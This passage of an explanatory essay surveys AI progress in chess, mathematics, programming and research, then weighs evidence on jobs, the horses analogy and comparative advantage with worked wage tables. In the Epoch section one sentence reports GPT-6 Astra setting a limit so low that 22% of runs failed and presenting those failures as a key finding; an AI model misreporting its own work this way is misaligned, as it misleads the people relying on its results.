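A clear score does seem to matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. In both fields a computer can check answers, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. AI companies have also worked especially hard on these fields, which may partly explain the acceleration.

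### From chess to other skills

Moravec extended the lesson of chess to human abilities in general. In 1998 he compared these abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand–eye coordination and social skills on the peaks. He compared the advance of computers to a flood that had covered the lowlands and reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within about fifty years. He saw Deep Blue's victory as an early stage of this process.

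The order Moravec predicted has held up fairly well. Programs mastered chess long before a robot could challenge good table tennis players. But he expected theorem proving to be about as hard for machines as chess, and they took almost thirty years longer to overtake mathematicians. As with Go and Stratego, more computing power wasn't enough without a suitable method.

Gwern's reply to Cowen and Kasparov also supports extending the pattern to work outside games. Gwern argues that anyone who accepted their hopeful lesson from centaur chess can't dismiss chess as irrelevant now that human partners no longer improve the computer's play. In a comment under avturchin's post, Gwern adds that Cowen no longer brings up the example. The argument doesn't apply to someone who never thought chess was a guide to other work.

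Gwern was answering the objection that games such as chess offer limited options and full information. Hidden information is less of an obstacle than it was in 2018, because machines have since beaten leading players at Stratego. The number of options still matters. A chess player chooses from about 35 legal moves, while nobody can list all the experiments a biologist might run. This makes success at chess weak evidence about biology, but it doesn't show that machines will fail there, so the best evidence comes from their results at the work itself.

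### Mathematics

Recent results in mathematics look much like what happened in Go. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November using the company's internal models.

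These machines do more than search for counterexamples, the most game-like way to settle a problem. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Successes are still a minority of the attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the results OpenAI released in October for 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. So it fully solved about 6% of all the problems it tried. But each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, and a mathematician could easily spend years on one such problem without success.

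A machine's success also affects mathematicians differently from Go players. As djbinder points out, professional players can keep competing with each other however strong the engines become, but once somebody proves a theorem, it stays proved. A mathematician who hoped to prove it first can no longer do so.

Proving theorems is only part of mathematics, though. Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse* that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do many new things, some of practical value. He gives this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well. That exception weakens the argument as a forecast of employment. If machines also become better at applying the ideas, people may still want to understand mathematics, as they still want to play chess, but it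 is less clear who would pay them to do it.

### Programming and research

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the estimated time a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is equivalent to about tenfold growth a year.

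The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical skilled workers by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

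Time horizons are also unlike Elo ratings in that equal increases don't have the same meaning at every level. A 100-point Elo lead always predicts the same score, but multiplying a task's length by ten doesn't always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This means time horizons overstate some of the earlier progress, but the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the effect can't explain much of the growth since.

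Tasks that require judgement are a greater problem for the forecast. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so their current weakness isn't evidence of a permanent limit.

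Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models met 65% of the requirements it sets for its staff. They did better at clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than at open-ended ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

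*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in the November round, and none met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A benchmark score can therefore be a poor guide to how much of a job a model can do.

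A score of 82% doesn't mean that AI can replace 82% of the staff, because a person still has to find and correct the mistakes in each piece of work, which may take almost as long as doing it from scratch. But progress can also seem sudden to an employer. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and the group now partly automates that work.

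Reliability explains much of the gap between how AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, perform on benchmarks and how they perform in offices. At OpenAI, agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They fail at 75% of complex coding tasks that involve the software for running trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) instead examines how long a task can be for agents to succeed 80% of the time. His figures imply only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. An extrapolation from benchmark results gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long for the same models.

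Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. The comparison supports this for the companies' internal research, but it compares real tasks with an extrapolation rather than with tasks METR measured. Some of the real tasks may also be impossible to complete as specified.

Even so, these tools are already changing how research is done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's report on Anthropic, which estimates that the company's models have improved about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR attributes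 most of the acceleration to AI.

Chess engines got stronger on faster chips but did nothing to design those chips. If AI speeds up AI research, a forecast based on past trends could underestimate how fast machines will improve. It could still overestimate progress in work that depends on skills at which the new models are no better.

### Are people losing their jobs?

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs within five years. That deadline is more than three years away, and the evidence so far on jobs is mixed.

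The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that employers had changed the number of young workers more than their pay, and that the changes were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it. In the August 2026 revision, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than that of their peers in less exposed occupations. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

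The 19% gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more, and the study found no widespread displacement across the economy. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, the revised version reports that the gap shrinks after controlling for education and that some of it began before generative AI was common. AI may explain part of the gap, but the study can't establish how much.

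Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a national household survey. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or other groups. They still found no significant rise when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate.

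The two studies can both be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job may work in a shop instead, so employment in an exposed occupation falls without unemployment rising. That graduate may have lost much of the income they could once have expected from a degree, which a study of unemployment wouldn't measure.

Surveys of workers also miss some of AI's effects on jobs. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). But workers can't report losing a job that an employer never advertised, and those who lost a job may not know whether AI was the reason.

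A machine can also outperform people at a task without taking their jobs, because most jobs contain several tasks. Suppose an order takes a worker ten hours to fill, and a machine starts doing nine hours of that work. Each worker can now fill ten times as many orders. If customers buy ten times as much at the lower price, employment stays the same. If they buy only twice as much, four out of five workers are no longer needed.

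### Will people go the way of horses?

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that people's role in production might shrink as horses' role did after tractors arrived. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee took up the comparison in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways spread. The internal combustion engine then replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

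Railways increased the demand for horses, because trains carried goods between towns but horses still had to take them to and from the station. Another machine later removed that demand, and sixty years of growth had been no sign that it would fall. Steady employment after the first few years of generative AI is therefore weak evidence about how later systems will affect jobs.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the comparison between workers and horses had limits. Unlike horses, people can own machines and live on the income, and they can vote for governments that share it. People also value each other's company, so some will pay for a human waiter or actor even if a machine would do the job well. These differences could protect people's living standards, but only the preference for human company protects their jobs, and owning machines helps only those who can afford them.

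### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply that people can keep working even if machines are better at everything. Their reason is comparative advantage, the principle that each worker, human or machine, should do the task that means giving up the least other output. Suppose a firm needs to answer 40 customer calls and wants to write as many reports as it can.

| Output per hour | Reports | Calls |
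|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 40 |
| Person | 1 | 10 |

The machine is 20 times as fast as a person at writing reports and four times as fast at answering calls. Answering a call takes the machine as long as writing half a report, but takes a person only as long as writing a tenth of one. If the firm has one hour of machine time and four hours of human work, it should give the calls to people, which yields 40 calls and 20 reports. Swapping the tasks would yield 40 calls and only 4 reports. Without people, the machine would need its whole hour to answer 40 calls, so the firm would get no reports.

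The example shows why people can remain useful, but not how much they will be paid. A person answers ten calls in an hour, and the machine could answer the same ten in 15 minutes. If the firm can rent more machine time, it will never pay more for an hour of human work than for 15 minutes of machine time.

| Price of an hour of machine time | Highest hourly pay for a person |
|---|---|
| $200 | $50 |
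| $80 | $20 |
| $20 | $5 |
| $4 | $1 |

Whatever machine time costs, there is some wage at which the person is worth hiring. But if people can't live on less than $15 an hour, or the law forbids paying less, the jobs disappear once machine time costs less than $60 an hour. Employing someone also involves expenses beyond the wage, such as a desk and a supervisor. If those come to $6 an hour, the firm wouldn't gain by hiring a person even for no pay once machine time costs less than $24 an hour. Horses also had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but using them still meant paying for their feed.

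Comparative advantage therefore protects jobs, but not wages, when pay can fall far enough and the other costs of employing people are small. In the Stanford results, firms hired fewer young people instead of paying them less. This suggests that pay adjusts slowly, so comparative advantage may not protect jobs either.

Better machines can lower wages even if machine time stays expensive. Suppose the machine learns to answer 400 calls an hour but writes reports no faster. A person now has a comparative advantage in reports. The machine takes three minutes to write a report, which costs $10 at $200 an hour, so the firm would pay a person at most $10 to write one. The person still has a job but has had to change tasks, and the maximum wage has fallen from $50 to $10.

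Wages are safer while machine time is scarce and has more valuable uses. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. For now, the price gives people some protection from the best models, but not from cheaper ones that do the task well enough. If the price of machine time halved every two years, roughly the pace at which AI chips have improved per dollar, it would fall from $200 an hour to $20 in less than seven years.

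Cheaper machines also lower the prices of the things they produce. A worker whose pay falls from $50 to $5 could still buy about as many reports and calls as before. Rent might not fall, because machines can't make more land. Food and electricity could even become more expensive if data centres compete for the same land and power.
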